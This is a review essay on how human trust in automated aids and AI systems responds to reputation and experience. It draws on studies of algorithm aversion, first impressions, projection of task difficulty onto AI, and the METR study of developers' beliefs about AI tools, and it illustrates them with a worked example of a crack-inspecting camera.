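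| | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Initial trust | Trust settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 2.21 | 1.88 | 64% | 70% |
| Disbelievers | 0.43 | 6.48 | 18% | 11% |
| Oscillators | 0.04 | 0.07 | 52% | 53% |

The largest group gave failures slightly less weight than successes, and their trust ended up close to calibrated. So not everyone gives failures extra weight, although this was common in Guo and Yang's data. Disbelievers gave a failure 15 times the weight of a success, so under the model, more experience would only have confirmed their low opinion.

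Disbelievers' distrust of the detector lowered their scores. They checked its result themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers. They did not detect threats significantly better, and they scored lower on the steering task, which they had to leave to check. Their total score averaged 963 points, compared with 1,082 for Bayesian decision makers.

These fitted values are weaker evidence about prior weight than they seem. The average starting stocks of the Bayesian decision makers add up to 360, and each trial added only about 2, so their initial opinion would count as much as about 170 outcomes. That is ten times the estimate from the speed-dating task. But their trust began close to where it would have settled, so a strong prior and a weak one predict almost the same ratings. In the model, larger stocks also mean less scatter in the ratings, so people who simply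 answered consistently could appear to have strong priors.

Chung and Yang built a decision tree that predicts which group a person belongs to from seven characteristics, including neuroticism and expectations of automation. It was right 70% of the time. Always guessing "Bayesian decision maker" would also have been right for 70% of the 130 participants, but would never have identified a disbeliever.

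### Recent outcomes

Both formulas use only the totals. A camera gets the same final estimate whether its three mistakes come in the first three castings or the last three. This is right if the agent's ability is constant. If the camera's software changes or its lens gets dirty, recent castings are better evidence for Ruth than old ones.

She could allow for this by reducing the weight of everything she already knows by 10% before adding each new outcome. If this includes the camera's reputation, the reputation's influence will fade faster too. In the earlier example with a prior weight of 10, the gap between the estimates of people told 90% and people told 50% would be 14 points instead of 20 after ten tasks, and less than 1 point instead of 8 after 40 tasks. However, her estimate would never settle. For an agent that is always 80% reliable, it would keep fluctuating, typically by about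 nine points either side of 80%.

In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) examined whether earlier trials affect people's trust in the current agent. Their 80 participants had 20 seconds to search a hidden grid for unusual circles alongside one of three automated agents, identified by colour. One agent reported all the unusual circles it passed over, one reported half, and one reported a fifth. Participants were not told these figures but could work them out. The agents also used three strategies: sweeping the grid row by row, moving at random, or going straight to each unusual circle.

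The experiment had 63 trials in three blocks. For one group, the agent's capability changed within each block while its strategy stayed the same. For the other group, capability stayed the same within each block while strategy changed. After every trial, people rated their trust in the agent.

The researchers compared two ways of predicting the ratings. A linear regression used only the current agent's capability. A time-series model also used the trust ratings and prediction errors from the preceding trials. The table gives the prediction errors on a scale from 0 to 1:

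| | Capability changed within blocks | Capability constant within blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| Time-series model fitted to the same group | 0.067 | 0.048 |
| Time-series model fitted to the other group | 0.094 | 0.067 |

Including earlier trials improved the model's predictions for the group Dekarske and colleagues had fitted it to. When they applied it to the other group, it was barely better than the regression in one case and worse in the other. They suggest that recency bias may affect how people weigh capability and strategy, but the data can't establish this because everyone within a group saw the agents in the same order. A time-series model can pick up that order as well as any influence of recent experience on trust, and the researchers attribute some of the model's coefficients to cycles in the design.

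### Colleagues' reports as evidence

Ruth may still hear about the camera after she starts working with it. On days when Piotr uses it, she doesn't see its verdicts, but he can tell her how much he trusts it. In *Enabling Team of Teams*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) extended the earlier model to include such reports. The result is the trust inference and propagation model, which *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes as the first mathematical framework for trust in teams of several people and several robots.

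The model treats Ruth's own observations as before. When Piotr reports his trust, she compares it with hers and updates one of her two stocks of experience:

- If his trust is higher, her positive stock grows by a × (her trust in Piotr) × (his trust − her trust).
- If his trust is lower, her negative stock grows by b × (her trust in Piotr) × (her trust − his trust).

The constants a and b express how strongly she responds to good and bad reports. Suppose her positive and negative stocks are 6 and 4, so her trust in the camera is 60%. Suppose also that she trusts Piotr at 0.8 and both constants are 10. If he reports 90%, her positive stock grows by 10 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 2.4, and her trust rises to 8.4 / 12.4, or 68%. If he reports 30%, her negative stock grows by the same amount and her trust falls to 6 / 12.4, or 48%.

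A report that matches her own trust changes nothing in this model. This is a weakness, because if Piotr also arrived at 60% after watching 50 castings that she did not see, she should become more certain of her estimate, and later surprises should move it less. The rule also treats repetition as new evidence. If Piotr repeats his 90% every morning without using the camera again, her trust keeps rising towards 90%.

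Guo and colleagues proved that trust converges under this rule if the agent's reliability and people's trust in each other stay constant. Someone who only hears reports ends up with the same trust as the person who makes them, including that person's bias. If Piotr counts failures three times as much as successes, his trust in an 80% reliable camera settles at 57%, and so does Ruth's if she depends entirely on his reports.

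If both use the camera, they influence each other. Suppose they take turns, trust each other completely and have response constants of 1, and Ruth weighs successes and failures equally. The equations then give a final trust of about 72% for Ruth and 60% for Piotr. Without each other's reports, they would have reached 80% and 57%. Sharing opinions brings their levels of trust closer together, but Ruth moves away from the truth by more than Piotr moves towards it.

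To test the model, Guo and colleagues had 15 pairs of people search for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, every participant worked with one drone at ten locations and then saw how many it had got right. They rated their trust in that drone. Then they saw their partner's rating of the other drone, but not the record it was based on, and updated their own rating of the other drone.

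Average trust in the better drone rose from 0.57 to 0.83, and average trust in the worse one fell from 0.61 to 0.46. People's initial trust in the worse drone was almost exactly right, but experience led them to undertrust it. Both final figures are close to where trust would settle if failures counted about 1.8 times as much as successes. This calculation is rough because trust may not have settled within 15 sessions, and people may not have used the rating scale to estimate accuracy.

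Guo and colleagues report that their model predicted people's ratings with significantly smaller errors than a simpler model that used only direct experience. The improvement shows that people's ratings responded to their partners' reports, but the simpler model was a weak comparison. It could not change a person's trust in a drone they had not used in that session, and the researchers had explicitly asked participants, on screen, to update that rating using their partner's. They had also told participants that honest ratings would help their partner and could increase the bonus, which depended on the pair's joint accuracy. The model assumes such honesty, so it would need a way to discount praise from a supervisor who wants the camera to look like a good purchase.

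## How people read a record: errors, order and task difficulty

An updating formula that uses only totals gives the camera's three mistakes equal weight. But Ruth may care a great deal whether they came first or last, and whether the camera missed hairline cracks or cracks she could see from across the room. She may also react more strongly to the mistakes because a machine made them.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

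People often give up on an automated aid after seeing it err, even if it performs better than they do. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises experiments in which Dzindolet and colleagues found this. People who had never used the aid tended to assume it was trustworthy. Once they had worked with it, they trusted it less and tended to neglect it. The neglect disappeared when people received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own.

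*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested the effect of experience more directly, in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and used real applications to predict how successful past students had been, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

Before the main task, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the students' true percentiles. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how far off those forecasts were, a third saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for the next ten students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's true percentile.

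The model outperformed the humans in all five studies. But people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Overconfidence can't fully explain this, because the effect also appeared in the fourth study, which used another person's forecasts instead of the participant's own. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake.

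A forecast of a student's percentile is rarely exactly right, so everyone who watched the model also saw it make errors. Comparing these groups can't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of watching the model. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* helps separate the two because it measured trust in an automated vehicle's signals to pedestrians both before and after the signals malfunctioned. Average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 while the signals worked, then fell to 4.04, below its starting level, after people saw them fail.

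People often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, suggest that the cause may be a "perfect automation" schema, the expectation that machines are flawless.

High expectations can justify a sharp fall in trust. Suppose Ruth thinks the camera is equally likely to be flawless or 80% accurate, so she expects 90% of its verdicts to be right. A single mistake shows that it isn't flawless, and her estimate falls to 80%. If she also expects 90% from Piotr, because she has seen him judge 90 of 100 castings correctly, one more mistake only lowers her estimate of him to 89%. She is right to react more strongly to the camera's mistake. She goes wrong only if she then prefers a colleague who is right 75% of the time, which is the kind of choice many of Dietvorst's participants made. High expectations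 alone can't explain that choice, because people who choose the worse forecaster must also be underestimating the machine or overestimating the human.

An experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, which Zhang and colleagues describe, suggests that people underestimate the machine. Participants managed a simulated warehouse with an aid that was right 75% of the time, after reading that its reliability was 60%, 75% or 90%. Those who had read 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who had read 90% estimated it more accurately. The 75% group is the most informative, because its members still underestimated the aid after reading the true figure and seeing it confirmed.

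This would happen if people gave failures extra weight. Suppose the aid's record feels to them like 60%, and they settle halfway between that and the figure they read. Those who read 75% will estimate 67.5%. Those who read 90% will estimate 75%, which is correct only because the figure they read was too high by as much as their impression of the record was too low.

In other experiments, people relied more on an imperfect model after seeing its record. In Yin and colleagues' first speed-dating experiment, people followed the model more after a feedback screen showed them only its total score next to their own. Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, saw every miss and had to work out for themselves who was ahead. Since comparative feedback also ended the neglect in Dzindolet's experiments, comparing a machine's score with their own may stop people from dwelling on its individual errors. Researchers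 could check this by showing the same record in both forms.

People also tolerate errors better if they have some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further studies, which found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

### Early and late mistakes

If people's first impression of an AI teammate colours how they judge it afterwards, early mistakes will damage trust more than the same mistakes made later. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second chance for a first impression?*, tested this with 201 people who took part in three sessions, each two days apart. In each session, they twice searched 12 housing listings for the only one that met a client's requirements. They could ask an automated adviser for a suggestion and check it against the requirements before submitting it. Within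 a session, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. There were eight possible sequences of good and bad sessions, and each of eight groups had a different one. Everyone rated their trust in the adviser after each session.

Among people who had only one good session, those who had it first reported more trust on average than those who had it last (p = 0.013). Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence that first impressions matter. But they averaged each person's three ratings, and a good first session can raise all three while a good last session can raise only one. The table shows what the simple updating formula predicts for people who start with an expectation of 50%, treat it as worth one session, and give every session equal weight:

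| Good session | Trust after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 50% | 38% | 54% |
| Second | 25% | 50% | 38% | 38% |
| Third | 25% | 17% | 38% | 26% |

All three end with the same trust, but their averages differ by up to 28 points. A better test of first impressions would compare only the ratings after the third session, when everyone has seen the same number of good sessions.

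The formula predicts an equally large gap between people who had two good sessions followed by a bad one and people who had the bad one first, but the researchers found no significant difference. With only about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference by chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that first impressions have special weight.

A bad start did not keep trust low either. When two good sessions followed a bad one, trust rose after each. Among people whose adviser had been wrong for two whole sessions, about 70% of those who looked at its suggestions in the third submitted them. They could check a suggestion before submitting it, so they didn't need to trust the adviser. But they did need to keep asking, and among people who never received good advice, the share who consulted the adviser fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last,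 so most of them would not have noticed if it had improved.

### Automation that gets better or worse

In Tolmeijer's experiment, the adviser switched between being always right and always wrong, which is easy to notice. Three experiments by overlapping research teams used a more gradual change. In each of 300 trials, participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange, and an automated aid recommended an answer. The task was difficult because the ratio was 51 to 49. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

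*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues) reported the first experiment. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) repeated it but had people answer both before and after they saw the recommendation. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) revealed the correct answer after every trial.

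| | Correct answer revealed | Trust in the improving aid | Trust in the worsening aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Fell | Started high, then fell |
| Holland and colleagues | No | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | No detectable change | No detectable change, but higher throughout |

None of the three found that trust rose as the aid improved from 50% to 100%. Rittenberg and colleagues also tested a group whose aid started at 70%, and in that group trust did rise. They conclude that trust is hard to recover once people have used an unreliable system, and recommend that people start using a system only once it is reliable enough.

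The two experiments without feedback provide little evidence about how people respond to performance they can see, because their participants saw so little of it. Someone who judges 65% of the images correctly alone will agree with a perfect aid 65% of the time and with an aid that guesses at random 50% of the time. Over 50 trials, that is about 32 agreements instead of 25, a difference few people would notice.

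Holland and colleagues also measured the switch fraction, which tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it got worse. The two trends differed significantly, although neither was significant by itself. The accuracy of people's final answers followed the aid's reliability much more clearly, but this isn't evidence that they adjusted to it. A person who is right 65% of the time and switches in 40% of disagreements, whatever the aid's reliability, will have a final accuracy of 79% with a perfect aid and 59% with a random one.

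The 2025 experiment is harder to explain away, because participants could see whether the aid had been right each time. By the end, it had been right in about 225 of 300 trials for both groups. In the last 50, the improving aid had made no mistakes, and the worsening one had been wrong half the time. People whose aid had started well still trusted it more. Neither the total record nor the recent record can account for this gap, so it looks like the effect of a first impression. (A sentence in the paper's discussion says that trust decreased in both groups, but this contradicts its own results and matches those of Rittenberg and colleagues.)

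These results call for caution because the experiment had only 80 participants, and the published statistics suggest that the analysis treated each person's ratings from different blocks as if they came from different people. That would exaggerate the certainty of the gap between the groups and make a real change over time harder to detect. Some participants may also have paid little attention, and people who ignore the task will tend to give trust ratings that change little whatever the aid does. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers excluded 59 of 139 people because their unaided answers were too close to guesswork, but the 2025 paper mentions no such check.

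If the result holds up, it limits the claim that performance governs trust. In their Tetris experiment, Becker and colleagues did not test what happens when an agent's skill changes. Players may have formed an opinion in the first few turns and kept it. Early performance would then quickly replace reputation but keep shaping trust, as reputation had, long after better evidence was available. If Ruth's camera worked perfectly for a month and dust then slowly covered its lens, she might still trust it as much as she did in the first week.

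Larger or more obvious changes do affect trust. Tolmeijer's participants lost trust whenever a bad session followed a good one. In Dekarske and colleagues' search task, where colours identified the agents, the current agent's capability alone predicted trust ratings fairly well. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated X-ray task by Pop and colleagues in which the aid's reliability either fell from 100% to 80% or rose from 60% to 80%. People revised their estimates accordingly, and those with high expectations of automation were more sensitive to the change. Ruth would probably notice if the camera suddenly started getting every second casting wrong.

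### Mistakes on easy tasks

According to earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite, mistakes on easy tasks damage trust more than mistakes on difficult ones, partly because people notice them more. People may also conclude that an agent that fails at an easy task can't do hard ones, which is usually a sensible conclusion when the agent is human.

Suppose Ruth gets a new colleague. She thinks that a good inspector catches 99% of wide cracks and 80% of hairline cracks, and that a poor one catches 80% and 30%. She considers the colleague equally likely to be good or poor, so she expects them to catch 55% of hairline cracks. By Bayes' theorem, her estimate should change as follows after she has seen them inspect one cracked casting:

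| What Ruth sees | New estimate for hairline cracks |
|---|---|
| Colleague misses a wide crack | 32% |
| Colleague misses a hairline crack | 41% |
| Colleague catches a wide crack | 58% |
| Colleague catches a hairline crack | 66% |

The missed wide crack lowers her estimate most, because a good inspector would almost never miss one. Now suppose the new colleague is the camera, which catches 75% of each kind of crack because it fails when light reflects off the metal, however wide the crack is. If Ruth reasons about it as she would about a person, one missed wide crack leads her to expect it to catch only 32% of hairline cracks. She catches 50% of them herself, so she takes over checking for hairline cracks, even though the camera would have caught 75%.

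Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this kind of reasoning human projection. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard.

Other people then predicted, for small rewards, how well ChatGPT would do. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, so they expected difficulty to affect it only half as much as it affects humans. Next, the researchers showed them ChatGPT's answer to one problem and asked them to reconsider their prediction for a different, hard one. Successes on hard problems raised people's predictions about 13 points more than successes on easy ones, according to the fitted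 trend. Failures on easy problems lowered them about 5 points more than failures on hard ones. This is the same pattern as in Ruth's table, but here it misled people, because ChatGPT's chances were unrelated to a problem's difficulty.

People's sense of difficulty sometimes helps predict which tasks an AI system will fail at. *Fast and flexible* (2021) compared people with competition programs on abstract visual puzzles. Human and program accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.35, largely because the programs failed at the hardest puzzles and solved some of the easiest. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that an unfamiliar system will fail at the tasks people find hard, but this causes trouble when people keep assuming it after the system's results have contradicted it.

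To test whether experience corrects this error, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI. Humans solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants saw the colour of each problem and learned whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they chose who would solve ten more problems of each colour.

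The best plan was to give the blue problems to the human and the green ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2, and giving everything to the human 10.1. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of people chose the best plan and 34% gave everything to the AI. When the researchers presented the same AI as an impersonal black box, 73% chose the best plan and 15% gave everything to the AI. Many people learned the pattern, but more did so when the system seemed less like a person. The common mistake was to overtrust the AI, because its success on hard problems made people expect too much of it on easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain why some studies find aversion to algorithms and others a preference for them.

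They found a similar effect outside mathematics with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. For example, if somebody asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than a recommendation for baby food. Of the parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of links to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

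The two groups saw equally poor records but drew different conclusions. Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction to strange mistakes unjustified, because this chatbot was usually very helpful. But strange mistakes might be more common in bad chatbots than in good ones, in which case parents would be right to take them more seriously. To settle this, researchers would have to compare the mistakes of many chatbots.

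### From one answer to another subject

A language model can answer questions on almost anything, so people also have to decide how far a success or failure in one subject applies to others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people making this judgment. Each person estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and then revised the estimate.

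For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change how people expected the other to be answered. A program trained to predict these changes gave a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colours would seldom affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer was more likely to. The wrong answer has more effect because people assume that anyone who knows chemistry can also name colours.

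This way of generalising misleads people when a model's abilities are uneven. In one example, people saw Llama-2 correctly calculate a quantity in economics and became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well their right and wrong answers matched what people would expect. GPT-4, the most capable, scored highest when right and wrong answers counted equally. It scored lowest when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for someone who uses a model only if they are 99% sure it will be right. The researchers conclude that a more capable model can inspire false confidence.

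The evidence that GPT-4 ranks last is weak. It scored 0.379, while the best model, the much weaker Alpaca, scored 0.392. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, these scores mostly reflect how much people doubt a model's wrong answers. They imply that people would give a wrong answer from either model a little over a 60% chance of being right, with a difference of only a point or two between the models. The scores also come from a sample of 500 question pairs and rely on the program's predictions of people's beliefs, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance. It is more worrying that people would be so confident in every model's wrong answers.

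Newer models are far better than GPT-4 and ChatGPT 3.5 and may fail on different questions. People's expectations may also have changed, since Vafa and colleagues thought expectations might shift once people understood language models better. Researchers would have to measure both again to know whether the mismatch has grown or shrunk. Even if it has shrunk, people who use a model that rarely fails have few chances to learn where it fails.

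## When reputation outlasts experience

In the Tetris experiment, the researchers detected no effect of the agent's reputation once people had played with it. In other studies, a false figure or a story about a partner's character still had an effect after days of use or dozens of rounds. The reasons differ from case to case, and the effect sometimes lasts in people's opinions and sometimes in their behaviour.

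### False figures

Suppose the camera is right 75% of the time, but Ruth's supervisor misremembers the test report and tells her 60%. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) tested whether a few days of work would correct an opinion like Ruth's. They used their simulated warehouse and its 75% reliable aid, and ran one experiment over two days and another over four.

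At first, people expected the aid to be as reliable as they had read it was (60%, 75% or 90%). Those who had read 60% then underestimated it for the rest of the experiments, while those who had read 90% were about right after the first day. Barg-Walkow and Rogers conclude that low expectations have long-lasting effects, which suggests that a bad reputation continues to affect people's expectations for longer than a good one once they have used the aid.

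That asymmetry may not be real. Even the people who read the correct figure underestimated the aid. The stated figures of 90% and 60% may therefore have kept the same influence, with the first offsetting that error and the second adding to it. If the stated figures had lost all their influence, all three groups should have been equally wrong.

The false figures made little difference to how the groups used the aid, and use stayed level or rose with experience. Participants had two tasks to do at once, so ignoring the aid would have taken attention they needed for the other task. They may also have thought a 60% reliable aid was still worth following, just as Piotr kept delegating after bad reports lowered his estimate of the camera.

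An earlier report from the same university, *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009), did find an effect on use. The researchers gave younger and older adults slightly different descriptions of an automated aid for a simulated warehouse, where they received packages and dispatched trucks. They measured separately whether people acted when the aid raised an alarm and whether they carried on when it stayed silent. Expectations changed how much people depended on the aid, and the effect lasted through some successes and failures before it apparently disappeared. After that, people based their dependence on the errors they had seen in its alarms.

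The two results are compatible if reputation affects use only briefly, because an average over a whole day could easily hide a difference that lasted for the first few trials. By Thursday, Ruth might be giving the camera the right amount of work and still be telling Piotr that it gets four castings in ten wrong.

Participants in the experiment also had to stay with the aid for days, so even those who had read the 60% figure collected plenty of evidence about it. At the plant, Ruth could switch the camera off on Monday morning and never find out that the figure was wrong. Such experiments therefore probably understate how long a bad reputation affects use outside the laboratory.

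### Descriptions that omit the failures

A reputation can also be false because of what it leaves out. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 drivers one of three descriptions of a system that controls a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. One description was realistic and covered every way the system could fail, one was idealised and mentioned no failures, and one was wrong.

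Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that drivers' incomplete and wrong ideas of what the system could do became realistic with experience. The initial descriptions still had a lasting effect on trust, which was lower the more effort drivers had needed to correct their ideas. The idealised description raised trust only at the beginning, and trust then declined steadily as drivers ran into limitations they hadn't been told about.

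The updating formula can't produce this result, because it always gives a system with a better reputation a higher estimate after the same record, even if the difference becomes tiny. If drivers trust a system less because somebody praised it too much, they must be responding to something besides its success rate, such as the surprise itself or the feeling that the description misled them.

Another, less emotional explanation is that people who know about a limitation read the record differently. Suppose Ruth's camera misjudges wet castings, and the three it got wrong were the only wet ones among the ten. If her supervisor had warned her, she could set those three aside and count seven successes out of seven on dry castings. With a stated accuracy of 95% and a prior weight of 10, her estimate for dry castings would be 16.5/17, or 97%. Without the warning, she would estimate 82.5% for all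 castings, which is far too low for dry ones and far too high for wet ones.

Ruth might work out on her own that water is the problem, as the drivers eventually came to understand their system. Until then, she would blame the camera in general for failures that water causes. A truthful description of limitations can therefore stay influential for a long time without doing harm, because experience keeps confirming it.

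### Moral character

In *Perceptions of moral character modulate the neural systems of reward*, Delgado, Frank and Phelps (2005) report a brain-imaging experiment in which participants played a trust game with three hypothetical human partners. What participants had read about a partner's character affected their behaviour until the end, although their stated opinions had changed. Delgado and Dilmore (2008) describe the procedure in more detail in *Social and Emotional Influences on Decision Making and the Brain*.

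Participants read about three partners, then played 24 rounds with each. The "good" partner had recently saved a woman from a fire in a club. The "bad" one had tried to sell heat tiles from the space shuttle Columbia on auction sites. The "neutral" one had narrowly missed a flight that crashed. In each round, the participant received a dollar and either kept it or shared it. Sharing tripled the money, and the partner then either split it with the participant or kept everything. Each partner split the money in 50% of rounds.

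Before the game, participants rated the partners' morals in line with the stories. Afterwards, their ratings of the three partners no longer differed. Yet participants shared more often with the "good" partner than with the "bad" one throughout the game, including the last rounds. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found the reverse, with reputation lasting in people's opinions but hardly affecting what they did.

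Delgado and colleagues suggest that the stories interfered with learning. The caudate nucleus, a brain region that helps people learn from rewards, usually responds differently to good and bad outcomes. In this experiment, its response differed clearly for the "neutral" partner, weakly for the "bad" one and not at all for the "good" one. So people may have given less attention to what a partner did if they already had an opinion of that partner.

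In the updating formula, each outcome would then count as less than one. Suppose a story has a prior weight of 10. After 24 rounds, it keeps 10/34 (29%) of its influence if every outcome counts fully, but 10/16 (63%) if each counts as only a quarter. Reputation would last longer because experience carried less weight, even though the reputation was no more credible than before.

But the ratings show that participants learned something, and the payoffs suggest another explanation for their behaviour. A shared dollar brought back $1.50 half of the time, or 75 cents on average, so participants would have earned more by keeping every dollar. Sharing pays only if the partner splits more than two thirds of the time. Someone who initially expected the "good" partner to split 80% of the time, and then saw 12 splits in 24 rounds, would still expect a rate above two thirds only if they had given the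 story as much weight as over 30 outcomes. That is roughly twice the prior weight that stated accuracy seemed to have in the speed-dating task.

Participants also shared with the "neutral" partner about half of the time, so they were not only trying to earn as much as possible. They may have preferred dealing with a good person even if they earned less. Delgado and Dilmore mention that people accept lower wages from an employer whose mission they admire. Such a preference would explain why the sharing continued after the ratings had converged, even if participants had learned from experience. The partners were hypothetical, so no good person stood to benefit, but participants may have acted on the preference anyway.

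The record was also unusually uninformative, because a partner who splits half of the time gives optimists and pessimists equal reason to feel confirmed. Zarolia, Weisbuch and McRae (2017) avoided this problem by using partners who were either trustworthy or untrustworthy with participants' money. Participants dealt with a partner repeatedly and also read brief descriptions of how that person had treated somebody else. The descriptions affected trust despite substantial first-hand experience in four studies that varied how often and in what order people read them.

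*Seeing Is Believing* (Fuller, Serva and Benamati, 2007) describes reputation's influence on trust and decisions in online commerce as transitory. An online shop's reputation can concern honesty as well as competence, so this conclusion is a reason not to assume that impressions of character always last.

A reputation for character may last longer than a reputation for skill. The contrast between the trust game and the Tetris game suggests this, as does the Game of Trust, where an agent's reputation affected trust and participants mainly had to judge its willingness to work. But these experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. The partners in Delgado's experiment were people rather than machines, and a rescue from a fire is far more memorable than a remark about someone's skill at Tetris. For a fair test, researchers would have to keep the agent and its record the same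 and introduce it to some participants as skilled or unskilled and to others as honest or dishonest, using descriptions that initially changed trust by the same amount.

There is at least one good reason to expect a difference. Ruth can learn from her ten castings how well the camera finds cracks. If she has heard that its manufacturer concealed faults in an earlier product, she can learn almost nothing from the castings about whether that is true or whether the manufacturer would do it again. She could watch the camera perform well for months and still reasonably be suspicious of the manufacturer's next software update.

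### Experience without outcomes

Sometimes people have plenty of experience but can't see the outcome that would correct them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found an example among programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

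Before each task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. After the study, they estimated how much the tools had helped. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the average results correspond to:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The tools had slowed the developers down, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, but the developers still believed they had been faster. Their average belief had moved by 4 percentage points, and it would have had to move by 43 to match the measured result. The comparison is rough because they forecast the effect on single tasks but later estimated it for the whole study.

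The developers knew how long they had spent on each task, but they did each one only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. With about 15 tasks each, ranging from minutes to hours of work, they would have struggled to notice a 19% difference.

The trial can't show that reputation caused the developers' optimism, because nearly all of them had used language models before and their optimism could have come from their own experience as well as from what they had heard. It also can't show that a comparison of the measured times would have changed their minds, because nobody received one during the study. Jones and colleagues' experiments with and without feedback are better evidence that seeing outcomes matters.

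The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect (38% less time to 9% more, and 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It thinks AI tools were probably speeding developers up more by early 2026. The finding about developers' beliefs doesn't depend on whether the tools speed them up or slow them down, and METR (2025) had already called it a much more robust lesson than the slowdown.

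People who can't see outcomes may judge a system by how it appears to work rather than by its reputation. In *Modeling the antecedents of system trust*, De Vries and Midden asked Dutch students to send imaginary cars across London with four route planners. The students learned whether a majority or a minority of people endorsed each planner. They saw the routes on a map and staked credits on them, but never found out whether a route was fast.

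Two of the planners consistently favoured main roads, while the other two picked at random from possible routes. Before using the planners, students had more trust in those with majority support. Afterwards, this difference remained only for the random planners. The experiment was small, and the paper reports 24 students, although most of its statistics imply 32. But de Vries, van den Berg and Midden (2015), in *Assessing technology in the absence of proof*, again found that consistent routes overrode the effect of other people's endorsements, while inconsistent ones did not. People also trusted routes that looked sensible more than routes that didn't.

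Experience therefore outweighed reputation, even though the experience contained no evidence of success. A planner that always takes main roads may be slow every time. People apparently inferred from the pattern that the planner had a reason for its choices. That is understandable, but the pattern is little evidence that the reason is good. Suppose Ruth's camera draws a neat red line wherever it detects a possible crack. After a week without pressure tests, she might trust it because its lines look careful, and forget that her supervisor had called it unreliable. If the supervisor was right, she would have been better off relying on the camera's reputation.

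### Colleagues' reports

In the cases so far, people heard about the agent before working with it, but in a team they continue to hear reports as they work. In *Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation*, De Vries and Midden (2008) examined when such reports change behaviour as well as opinions. In their first experiment, a positive evaluation of a route planner raised trust and a negative one lowered it, but neither affected whether people chose the automatic mode or planned routes manually. It made no difference whether a majority or a minority held the favourable opinion. People could see the routes on the screen, so they may have had something besides the evaluations to judge by.

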